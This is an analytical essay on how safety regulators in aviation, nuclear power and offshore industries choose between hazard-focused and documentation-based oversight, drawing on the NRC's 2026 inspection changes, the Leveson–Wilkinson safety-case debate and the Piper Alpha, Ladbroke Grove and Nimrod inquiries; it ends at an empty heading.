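The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers both likelihood and severity when it decides how much of an applicant's work to verify. EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2022) trace this risk-based approach to Regulation (EU) 2019/897. Point 21.B.100 governs the agency's "level of involvement". The UK version, set out in the UK CAA's *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, gives EASA's role to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA). It requires the CAA to assess how likely groups of compliance work are to contain an unidentified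 non-compliance, and how this could affect safety or environmental protection.

The applicant makes the first assessment by dividing its certification programme into meaningful groups of activities and data and assessing the risk of each, according to the training company Sassofia (2020). For the fuel system, one group might contain the tests and analyses for the gauges, and another might contain those for the software that uses the gauges. A later guide by Sassofia (2021) lists the four criteria as the novelty of the work, its complexity, the past performance of the company's design organisation, and the criticality of the item. EASA first judges the likelihood of an unidentified non-compliance and then assigns a risk class. Sassofia warns against confusing this likelihood with the probability that an unsafe condition will occur. A gauge could easily meet its probability target and still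 deserve attention if its maker had never certified one before.

For minor changes and repairs, the UK CAA's *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI)* reduces the judgement to three classes. Work that is not critical, novel or complex falls in class A. Non-critical work that is novel or complex falls in class B if the company has high or medium experience, and in class C if its experience is low or unknown. Critical work always falls in class C.

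In this British scheme, a good record cannot lower the class of critical work. The FAA's 2011 scoring sheet for software projects, by contrast, based most of its points on the company and its designees. But the European approach still depends on how the applicant describes its work. If a company presents a new function as a small variation on an old one and the regulator agrees, the regulator will examine the function less closely than its novelty warrants.

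### Giving a finding a colour

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) quantifies many of the problems its inspectors find. It launched its Reactor Oversight Process in April 2000 to replace a system that critics considered inconsistent, subjective and opaque. The new process gives every plant a baseline programme of inspections, and the NRC uses risk estimates to decide how often and how deeply to inspect each subject. It then adds inspections at plants with more serious problems.

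An inspector who finds that a company has performed badly must work out how much this increased core-damage frequency, the estimated number of times per year that an accident would badly damage the reactor's fuel. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), in force since 18 May 2026, compares the plant's core-damage frequency while the problem was present with its normal frequency. The size of the increase determines the colour of the finding. The Action Matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) sets the agency's response.

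| Colour | Increase in core-damage frequency per year | Usual response to one finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 10⁻⁶ | Baseline inspections only |
| White | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | An extra inspection that reviews the company's analysis of the causes |
| Yellow | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | A larger inspection, in which the NRC also assesses for itself how far the problem extends |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | The broadest inspection, which covers safety culture, and an improvement plan under NRC oversight |

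The NRC uses a second scale, with limits ten times lower, for the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. Subjects such as security and emergency planning need other criteria, because core-damage frequency does not capture them well.

Imagine a plant with a normal core-damage frequency of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per year. A poor maintenance procedure leaves a backup cooling pump unable to run, and without the pump the frequency would be 7 × 10⁻⁵. If the pump is out of action for a tenth of a year, the increase is

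(7 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

and the finding is White. If nobody notices for a whole year, the increase is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the finding is Yellow. At a plant with another spare pump, the same poor procedure might make so little difference that the finding is Green. A documentation audit could record an identical defect in all three cases.

The estimates come from probabilistic risk models, which combine fault trees with possible sequences of events. If a model underestimates how often pumps fail from a shared cause, a finding can receive a colour that understates its seriousness. The NRC therefore calls its process "risk-informed", meaning that staff also weigh evidence not included in the models. A review panel decides the preliminary colour of any finding that may be worse than Green, and the agency aims to settle the final colour within 255 days of identifying the problem.

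The colours apply only to problems caused by the company's poor performance. If the company could not reasonably have prevented the pump from breaking, the NRC would deal with the failure through other procedures. Companies must obey every rule, whatever the colour. But an inspector may drop a question about whether an ambiguous requirement applies if answering it would take a lot of work and the issue would have very low safety significance.

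On 14 May 2026, the NRC revised the Action Matrix, changing the criteria for entering its second, third and fourth columns and the treatment of White findings that a company identifies itself (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). Those findings now leave a plant in the first column, with no extra inspection beyond a review within the baseline programme, which gives companies a reason to look for their own problems. Other White findings put a plant in the second column, one Yellow puts it in the third, and several Yellows or one Red put it in the fourth. A company with a plant in the fourth column is normally expected to meet the agency's commissioners within six months. The NRC orders a plant in the fifth column to shut down.

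### The 2026 cuts to reactor inspection

Few plants move far along this scale. Five of the 95 operating US reactors were in the second column for 2025 (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*). Plants in the first column receive nearly all their scrutiny through the baseline programme, which the NRC reduced sharply in 2026.

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and a 2025 executive order directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The NRC staff's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (February 2026) proposed these changes to the yearly hours of direct inspection at a typical site. The security figures come from a companion proposal.

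| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem correction, performance indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The plan would concentrate inspection somewhat, raising reactor safety's share of inspection hours from 57 to 64 per cent. But it would also cut hours in every area, reducing the total by 38 per cent.

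The staff justified this by pointing to the industry's improved record. Over 25 years, the yearly number of accident precursors, events that could have been steps towards core damage, fell by about 60 per cent. Since 2020, emergency reactor shutdowns have occurred at roughly half the rate of the programme's first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green was about 70 per cent lower after 2015 than before, although changes to the security thresholds explain some of that fall. The precursors and shutdowns are stronger evidence because they depend less on how hard inspectors look. But all these improvements happened while plants received about 2,000 hours of inspection a year, so they cannot show what would happen with 1,245. The staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours the NRC needs.

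They also listed drawbacks. Without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss some hidden problems. Less inspection could also delay the discovery of early signs of decline.

The commissioners approved the plan with changes on 25 March, in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Engineering inspections, which look for design flaws in safety systems, had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. The staff proposed a single 175-hour inspection every year, but the commissioners changed this to one every three years, an average of about 58 hours a year.

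The staff wanted to abolish the separate team inspection of how companies find and correct their own problems. Inspectors had made 972 findings under that procedure in ten years, 12 of them White, but none of the White findings came from the team inspection. The commissioners were more cautious here and kept a smaller version of the inspection every three years. A procedure that the NRC (2026) issued in September gives it 64 to 81 hours per site.

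The NRC has also raised the threshold for recording a Green finding. Under the staff's proposal, a problem had to have an actual effect, such as an unplanned shutdown or a safety system that could not work. A weakness that might make equipment less reliable in future would count as minor. The company would still have to correct it, but it would not appear as a finding in a public inspection report. This saves effort on trivial issues but may hide patterns. The NRC identifies a plant-wide theme when an assessment period has at least 20 findings about human performance, or 12 about identifying and correcting problems. The staff expected the drop in Green findings to affect how these themes are identified.

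Some of the remaining work relies more on documents. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, inspectors will work remotely where document reviews and staff interviews are sufficient. The staff designed one radiation-protection inspection to be fully remote because experience had shown that it consisted almost entirely of checking documents and data. Security inspections are coming to rely less on documents. In April, the commissioners approved a programme that assesses a plant's security activities as a whole instead of checking separate requirements one by one. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* estimates that this takes about half the resources previously used.

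The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) lists finding the causes of declining performance before they create undue risk as one objective of the inspection programme. The staff plan to finish reviewing the changes by December 2028, and the commissioners have said that the agency could readjust inspections if safety performance declines significantly. The review will have to allow for the new threshold, which will reduce the number of Green findings even if the plants are no safer. Emergency shutdowns and accident precursors will be better indicators of safety, but a hidden design flaw may produce neither until a safety system has to work.

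## The theoretical arguments for and against each approach

Severe accidents are too rare to show quickly which method of oversight works better, so engineers and scholars have argued much of the dispute on theoretical grounds. One of the sharpest exchanges followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of April 2010, when a blowout on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. Many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, as Britain had done offshore after Piper Alpha. Leveson, who advised the presidential commission on the spill, studied the idea and opposed it.

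### Leveson's objections to safety cases

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, used "safety case" narrowly, to mean an argument for why a system is safe. She thought that writing such an argument encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence for what one already thinks. Engineers who set out to argue that an aircraft's tail-tank fuel system is safe will gather the tests it passed, and may never ask how a steep climb affects the gauges. Leveson held that reviewers are prone to the same bias. A reviewer could check every step of the fuel argument and still miss the effect of the climb, because no step mentions it. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

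Her remedy is to try to show how the system could be unsafe instead. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which discusses her criticisms, also argues that a good safety case must examine why a system may be unsafe. Some engineers advocate a "countercase", which argues for the opposite of the main claim. In the fuel example, engineers writing one would try to prove that the tank can overfill, which gives them a reason to look for the climb.

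Leveson also doubted that regulators could judge these arguments. In a thread called *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* on a mailing list for safety engineers, she argued that if companies may choose their own form of argument, a regulator needs experts in every method that any company might use (Leveson, 2014). She did not know many people who could do that job well, and did not think she could do it herself. She wrote that a European regulator had told her the systems in his industry had become too complex for his staff to understand, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. When she asked how they could tell whether the results were even reasonable without understanding the designs, he had no answer.

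A safety-case regime also needs many more people. By her figures, Norway's offshore regulator had about 100 staff working on compliance and audits, all with a master's degree or equivalent training, for 105 installations. Two American agencies shared about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or about one for every 58. She expected American oversight to become inadequate under a safety-case regime.

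Leveson preferred prescriptive rules, which need fewer regulators and pass on the lessons of past accidents. In a passage from her 2011 paper, reposted to a mailing list (Leveson, 2014), she warned that making every project rediscover those lessons would be very costly and error-prone. She classed the version of the airborne software standard then in use as prescriptive.

Tracy White, an engineer who used safety cases to communicate with a regulator, defended them in the *NYTimes* thread. In White's experience, people trained under prescriptive rules tend to argue that a system is safe because they did everything on the list, without explaining why the list was right for their project. A safety case can include the same rules, but its writers have to justify them. Rushby found this reasoning missing from technical standards.

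### Wilkinson's reply

Wilkinson's review, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, has the same title as Leveson's paper. His first objection was to her claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Leveson gave no source for the claim, and Wilkinson said published North Sea data did not support it. He had a stake in the matter, since he had worked on Britain's offshore regime and had been the main architect of Australia's offshore regulator.

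He took confirmation bias more seriously, agreeing that it was a real problem and saying that this was why the British and Australian regimes rely so heavily on rigorous challenge from the regulator. He thought that Leveson had paid too little attention to that challenge and that experienced regulators already followed most of her recommendations.

Wilkinson also denied that prescriptive rules avoid the difficulty of proving safety, since someone still has to justify the claim that following a rule will keep people safe. This is easier when the rule covers many similar systems. Leveson had pointed to the excellent record of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replied that one organisation runs those submarines and that they come in only a few classes, whereas many companies run offshore installations of very different designs. Rules written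 for one installation may not suit another, and he argued that rulemakers could never have kept up with changes in offshore technology.

Wilkinson's reply answers the charge of bias only for countries with a strong regulator. Leveson said the United States would never hire the staff this requires, and Wilkinson's insistence on rigorous challenge makes that shortage more serious. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the published criticisms of safety cases. Despite the tone of their exchange, Leveson and Wilkinson would both expect a safety-case regime to fail under a regulator that cannot challenge the companies, but they disagree about whether prescriptive rules could work instead.

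Others on the mailing list questioned whether the regimes differ as much as Leveson thought. She had noted that civil aviation, which has one of the best accident records, uses prescriptive regulation rather than safety cases. A contributor to the *NYTimes* thread answered that an aircraft's certification documents also form a fairly good safety case. In *Fwd: Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor wrote that companies present the same arguments for the same equipment to both kinds of regulator, and reported seeing no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. The observation about bias is one engineer's impression of respected colleagues, so it provides little evidence about assessors in a weaker regime.

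Habli, Alexander and Hawkins later reviewed the objections. They rejected some as based on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they considered confirmation bias a credible concern.

### Leveson and Thomas on certification

Leveson and Thomas (2023), in *Certification of Safety-Critical Systems*, criticised methods that civil aviation relies on. They argued that functional hazard assessments, fault trees and FMEA date from a time when engineers built mostly hardware and could reasonably blame accidents on broken parts. They restated Leveson's point that accidents can happen without any failure, and added that software links components that the probability calculations treat as independent. Human operators have also moved from pushing buttons to supervising computers, and nobody has a credible way to calculate how often they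 will make mistakes in that role.

Their argument counts against both approaches. Documentation-based oversight of software relies heavily on rigorous development, which does not correct a bad requirement. They were scathing about generic checklists that require reviewers to confirm that the requirements are complete but give them no way to check. Hazard-focused oversight suffers if its ranking of hazards depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate, or on a list of failures that omits accidents that happen when nothing has failed.

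Leveson and Thomas also objected to the timing of certification. Many companies validate a system only after they have built it, when a major change would be very expensive. The engineers then have a strong incentive to find a small patch they can call safe enough. Leveson and Thomas wanted companies to work out the safety requirements at the start and design the system around them, using methods such as STPA.

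They did not want less documentation. They observed that almost all accidents follow some kind of change, and recommended that engineers record the reasons for their designs and the assumptions behind them. For example, if the fuel system's engineers had recorded that its gauges read correctly only in level flight, someone planning steeper climbs would know to check the gauges.

The article is an opinion piece by two advocates of STPA and includes no data to support its claims about accidents. It also doesn't explain how regulators should certify complex software, listing this as a subject for new research. Leveson's earlier preference for rules based on precedent is harder to apply here, since a new kind of software has few past accidents to learn from.

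### When checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits had spread through British public life since the 1980s because they offered reassurance, though there was little evidence of how well they worked. Auditors often cannot examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records that are easy to audit. Power described two ways this goes wrong. Staff may keep the audit separate from their real work, so that it changes nothing, or reshape the work to suit the auditors. The audit becomes a ritual that reassures outsiders but gives them little information about what happens inside the organisation.

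The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe. It gives the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft as an example.

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, distinguish assessment, which is meant to find out how safe a system is, from assurance, which is meant to demonstrate safety to others. Many activities serve both purposes, and regulators typically assume that a check able to demonstrate safety would also have revealed danger. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in a system's safety out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems.

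One of their cases is the lithium-ion battery on the Boeing 787. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, scanned each one for debris and wrinkles inside the cells, and rejected fewer than 1 per cent. Investigators later found that the scanner could not show either defect at the settings used. GS Yuasa also drove a steel nail through a cell to see whether a short circuit would spread to its neighbours. It documented one such test, which it ran on a development version below the battery's maximum operating temperature, and concluded that a short circuit would not spread. Boeing's supplier Thales relied on GS Yuasa's figures in its fault tree and FMEA, and Boeing relied on Thales's analysis. The FAA reviewed the result and did not find the mistake.

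According to the assessment, a cell would vent smoke less than once in ten billion flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within ten days, when the fleet had flown fewer than 52,000 hours. If the estimate had been right, the chance of even one such event by then would have been about one in 200,000.

A little arithmetic shows how much comfort a clean result should give. Suppose that there is a 20 per cent chance that a system contains a serious flaw, and that a check would find the flaw 10 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the flaw is there becomes

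(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.18.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the batteries have a flaw. If a check would find the flaw 60 per cent of the time, a clean result cuts that chance to about 9 per cent. If the check is unlikely to find the flaw, a clean result barely changes the chance, although a manager holding the signed report may feel much safer. A scan that could never show the flaw leaves the chance at 20 per cent, however many batteries pass.

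Rae and Alexander suggest several reasons why competent people carry out such checks. They may already believe that the system is safe, as GS Yuasa did after putting more than 14,000 similar cells into service without a thermal runaway. The schedule may leave no time to fix a problem, so finding one looks like a failure of the safety team. Staff may also come to care more about completing a required activity than about what it might find. Rae and Alexander offer these causes only as tentative hypotheses, because their evidence comes from four disasters studied in hindsight, with no comparison group of projects that avoided accidents. They propose that researchers ask how often a safety activity has led anyone to change the design, and regulators could usefully ask companies the same question.

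### Where hazard-focused oversight can go wrong

Probative blindness can occur in hazard analysis as well as in box-ticking. The people who examined the Boeing 787 battery used fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), both standard tools of hazard analysis. The FAA had rightly singled out the battery as a novel danger and written nine special conditions for it, but the evidence it accepted was weak.

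A ranking can also direct attention to the wrong hazards. On Deepwater Horizon, the last protection against a blowout was a device meant to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. Analysts had written a 472-page risk assessment of its control system alone. A later investigation concluded that the device failed because the pipe had buckled and become hard to cut, a possibility the assessment did not cover. Leveson criticises two common aids to ranking in *Nancy's White Papers*, where she summarises her own papers. She says that the risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, has many limitations, and that bowtie diagrams omit the most important causes of accidents and underestimate the risk. An inspector who uses a bowtie to prepare for a visit, as Hopkins advised, could overlook those causes.

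A hazard missing from the list may get no scrutiny. Rae and Alexander cite an estimate that about 20 per cent of accidents involve a hazard that analysts failed to identify when they could reasonably have been expected to. They also describe an Australian government home insulation programme in which four workers died in 2009 and 2010. All four deaths involved poor training and supervision, and two were electrocutions involving foil insulation that installers had fastened with metal staples. Officials knew about the danger before they held workshops to draw up a risk register, but the finished register left out training and workplace safety. A fixed requirement to see every installer's training certificate might have exposed the problem without anyone having to rank it, though the programme's early audits focused mainly on fraud and also missed it.

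Hazard-focused oversight also gives inspectors more discretion. Two competent inspectors may rank the same dangers differently, so one company may face weeks of questions about a design that another gets through inspection in a day. The limited evidence that Rae and Alexander found on safety analysis suggests that results vary greatly with who performs it. Discretion also makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator, so that the regulator serves the industry's interests over the public's. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether an inspector ignored something as a favour or through honest judgement, whereas they can see when an inspector skips an item on a fixed list.

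Leveson reported that some American companies promoted safety cases in the hope of escaping rigorous procedural standards. Wilkinson answered that the British regime was neither cheap nor easy to comply with and gave companies more responsibility. Both could be right, since a company might welcome a safety-case regime only where it expects a lenient regulator. Regulatory capture is also possible under fixed rules, because an industry can lobby for weak rules, which every inspector will then enforce consistently.

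Finally, companies respond to what regulators examine. Suppose that a company cares only about money, that doing a piece of safety work costs c, and that the penalty for being caught without it is P. If the regulator would notice the omission with probability d, the company does the work only when

c < d × P.

If the company knows that the regulator will never examine a subject, d is zero and the company has no financial reason to do the work. Engineers have other motives, including professional pride and fear of an accident. But a manager who has to cut a budget will find it easiest to cut the work that the regulator doesn't examine.

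### A reviewer with 100 hours

A simple model with invented figures helps to show when these dangers outweigh the benefits of focus. A reviewer has 100 hours to examine a safety case with 50 claims. The reviewer could spend two hours on every claim and catch 10 per cent of the flaws, or spend ten hours on each of ten claims, catch 60 per cent of the flaws in those ten, and ignore the other 40 claims.

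Let s be the share of the total risk that lies in the ten claims, where risk means flaws weighted by the harm they could do. Focused review removes 0.6 × s of the risk, while uniform review removes 0.1. Focus therefore wins whenever

0.6 × s > 0.1, or s > 1/6.

Ten claims picked at random would hold a fifth of the risk on average, and examining them would remove 12 per cent of the total. Even a reviewer who does not know where the danger lies would therefore do better by concentrating on ten claims than by spreading the review across all of them. But if the two-hour check catches 15 per cent of flaws, concentrating is better only when the ten claims hold more than a quarter of the risk, which is more than a random ten would hold on average.

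| Share of risk in the ten claims | Risk removed by focused review | If the two-hour check catches 10% | If the two-hour check catches 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (a misleading ranking) | 6% | Uniform review wins | Uniform review wins |
| 20% (random picking, on average) | 12% | Focus wins | Uniform review wins |
| 30% (a slightly useful ranking) | 18% | Focus wins | Focus wins |
| 50% (a good ranking) | 30% | Focus wins | Focus wins |

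Reviewing randomly chosen claims in depth beats quick checks in the first version but not in the second, because the quick checks catch more flaws per hour in the second. The ten-hour review catches 6 per cent of a claim's flaws per hour in both versions, while the two-hour check catches 5 per cent in the first and 7.5 per cent in the second. Without a useful ranking of claims, the reviewer should choose whichever method catches more flaws per hour. That is deep review if the reviewer needs hours to understand a design, and quick checks if most flaws are easy to spot.

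A ranking can be worse than random even when every severity rating is correct, because the company may have worked hardest on the claims it rated most severe, leaving most of the remaining flaws in the other claims. EASA helps guard against this by assessing how likely it is that a mistake has gone undiscovered.

Focused review can also leave more risk than uniform review if it leads the company to neglect the claims outside the focus. Suppose that the ten claims hold 40 per cent of the risk. Focused review removes 24 points out of 100 and leaves 76, while uniform review leaves 90. But if the company knows which ten claims the reviewer will examine, it may take less care over the rest, which hold the other 60 points. If the risk in those claims grew by 23 per cent, it would add about 14 points and cancel the advantage of focused review. The company might also take more care over the ten claims,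 which would offset some of this increase.

The reviewer can limit neglect by keeping part of the choice unpredictable. For example, the reviewer could spend 60 hours on the six claims that matter most and 40 hours on four picked at random from the other 44. Each of those 44 claims would have a one-in-eleven chance of a ten-hour examination, so the company could not be sure that any claim was safe to neglect.

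The model leaves out the time it takes to rank the claims. If ranking takes 20 hours, only eight deep reviews are possible, and those eight claims must still hold more than a sixth of the risk. The model also treats all flaws as equally easy to find, although a quick check may catch nearly every missing test and almost no false assumptions. A reviewer can combine the methods by skimming all 50 claims, then using any signs of careless work to choose which ones to review in depth. The model also omits dangers that arise from how separately reviewed parts interact. The claims about the fuel system's software and its gauges could each pass a ten-hour review, and the tank could still overfill in a climb.

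## What public inquiries found outside civil aviation

After a disaster, a public inquiry can question witnesses, read internal papers and trace one failure of oversight step by step. It cannot show how often the same kind of oversight worked, because inquiries only follow accidents. Suppose inspectors check only paperwork on 80 of a country's 100 oil platforms, and this makes no difference to safety. The chance that the next five accidents all happen on those 80 is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Five inquiries in a row could then criticise a practice that had caused none of the accidents.

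### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the night crew of the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that the day crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance and covered the opening with a plate. Liquid gas leaked past the plate and exploded. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. The platform had a system of written permits to prevent this kind of mistake, but Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, found in his 1990 report that workers often did not follow it. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster, and Cullen thought the inspection was too superficial to be much use as a test of safety.

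Cullen concluded that Britain relied too heavily on detailed rules. A company could obey each rule without asking how a fire in one part of a platform might spread or cut off the crew's escape. He wanted every operator to do this analysis, mainly to satisfy itself that its platform was safe, and to submit the results to the regulator as a safety case. New regulations would set goals, though he expected some detailed rules to remain. Kelly's *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011) lists Piper Alpha among several accidents that prompted this change in British industry. He notes that these industries already had safety standards, but they were often based on prescriptive codes.

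The accident does not show which kind of inspection would have worked better. An inspector who started from the danger of a gas leak might have discovered that crews did not follow the permit system, and an auditor who compared the permits with the work in progress might have discovered the same thing.

### Ladbroke Grove

By the late 1990s, British railway companies also had safety cases. On 5 October 1999, a commuter train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit an express, killing 31 people. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in the previous six years. Cullen led this inquiry too, and heard evidence about how the new safety case system worked in practice.

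Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who later investigated the Nimrod disaster, collected some of this evidence in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Major Holden, a former railway inspector, told the inquiry that audits "tended to chase paper trails" and did not check what was happening in practice. He thought some auditors lacked the skill to do more and others believed their job was only to check compliance with the accepted safety case. They seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

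Another witness, an assistant chief inspector of railways, said using outside consultants to write safety cases was completely ineffective, because the people who ran the railway had to do the analysis themselves. Cullen noticed that safety cases were already becoming bureaucratic. He thought companies needed only to describe the methods they had used and say where to find the details.

These witnesses had long experience, but nobody had counted how many audits checked only the paperwork. Their evidence does show that companies could treat a safety case as one more compliance document within a few years of its introduction.

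### The loss of Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British military reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker aircraft over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of finishing, its crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire and one of smoke or hydraulic mist. They turned towards Kandahar airfield, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

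The hazard had built up through three changes to the design. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air from the engines through a bay beside a fuel tank. It extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and in about 1989 it added permanent equipment for refuelling in flight. Fuel could now overflow or leak into a bay containing pipes at 400 degrees. Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking coupling.

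The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod took from April 2001 to March 2005 to write and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. A team at the ministry carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave called the case "entirely outsourced", which leaves out the ministry's part.

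According to the review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the analysts had identified the fatal hazard, fire from the hot duct, and numbered it H73. But when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. For many of the unresolved hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. The review found that BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not tell them how much remained.

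Neither the ministry, as customer, nor QinetiQ, as its adviser, discovered this for itself. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's staff approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave says the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation. The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

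The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew that it existed. The complete safety case was available only at one computer terminal, in a BAE Systems office at Chadderton near Manchester.

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. That record proved little about one rare kind of fire. If the fleet's true rate was one such fire every 30 years, it still had about a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of going 30 years without one. The rate had probably risen, since the aircraft were older, the RAF was using them more heavily, and the refuelling equipment had been added later. The review said that the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

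The ministry's logistics organisation also had to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, and the review found that this pressure distracted managers from safety. A 1998 report had already warned that shrinking resources and growing demands could endanger the Nimrod fleet.

Critics of safety cases, including Leveson, cite Nimrod as an example of what is wrong with them, but Haddon-Cave found that if the people responsible had prepared this safety case with proper skill and care, they would have dealt with the fire risk and the aircraft would not have been lost. No inquiry can prove what would have happened, but his claim is more plausible than most such claims because the hazard was already on the list.

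Either kind of oversight, done properly, had a good chance of catching the problem. A clerk counting the open entries would have seen that the case was unfinished, and an engineer looking first for catastrophic hazards would have asked why fuel pipes ran so close to hot pipes.

### Haddon-Cave's remedy

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. He found that they gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and did not highlight the main dangers. They also described old aircraft as they were designed, ignoring wear and deterioration. Secretaries at consultancy firms had written some of the cases. Audits focused more on how the company had produced a case than on what it contained.

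He still called safety cases "invaluable" and recommended that the ministry keep them. But he wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people writing a safety case tended to assume that the aircraft was safe. A risk case would be "reasonable confirmation" that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. This standard, which British engineers abbreviate to ALARP, requires a company to reduce a risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Each type of aircraft would have a single case, backed by a single register of risks, and it would follow six principles:

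- Succinct.
- Home-grown, meaning that the armed forces or their regulator write it themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.
- Accessible to those people.
- Proportionate to the risks.
- Easy to understand.
- Document-lite, with no more paperwork than necessary.

Haddon-Cave wanted the regulator to own the risk case. Moving the work in-house would help with the ignorance of outside consultants, but a regulator may find it hard to challenge its own document. His review also called for independence throughout the regulatory system, so the ministry would have had to separate the people who wrote each case from those who checked it.

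In December 2009, the government accepted 62 of the review's 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle, according to the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator it created in April 2010. The government rejected the other four, including one to rename safety cases.

### Kelly's traps

Haddon-Cave also recommended Tim Kelly's short article *Are Safety Cases Working?* (2008), which lists seven traps. The table applies each trap to the tail-tank fuel system from earlier sections.

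| Trap | What goes wrong | Illustration from the fuel system |
|---|---|---|
| The apologetic safety case | The writers excuse a known weakness to avoid a redesign | The gauges read low in a climb, but this is acceptable because steep climbs are rare |
| The document-centric view | The aim becomes to produce a document | The project marks safety as finished on the day it delivers the report |
| The approximation to the truth | A neat claim hides unfinished work | A chart states that engineers have dealt with every hazard, but the hazard log still contains an open question about overfilling |
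| The prescriptive safety case | Routine detail takes the place of an argument | The team fills in the last aircraft's template with hundreds of pages of test results |
| Shelf-ware | Nobody uses the case after approval | An airline adopts steeper climbs without checking what the case assumed about the gauges |
| Imbalance of skills | People can write a case but nobody can challenge it | No reviewer knows enough about gauges to ask when they mislead |
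| The illusion of pictures | An elaborate diagram creates too much confidence | The argument fills a wall, and reviewers admire it without testing any step |

The Nimrod case fell into several of these traps. Its open hazards illustrate the third, and the single terminal at Chadderton illustrates the fifth.

The traps are a practitioner's classification, and Kelly's article does not measure how common each one is. But British nuclear inspectors have found similar problems. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide reproduces Kelly's traps and the faults Haddon-Cave identified, alongside a list of problems from the regulator's own work. In some safety cases, analysts assume without evidence in an early section that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, then treat this as a fact in later sections. In others, they treat an earthquake and a tsunami as separate hazards,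 although an earthquake can cause a tsunami.

The guide also warns that companies sometimes use probabilistic risk analysis to justify "doing nothing". The analysis may look impressive but rest on poor data, and managers who read only the summary won't know this. A regulator that uses risk estimates to decide when to inspect faces the same danger.

### Davis-Besse

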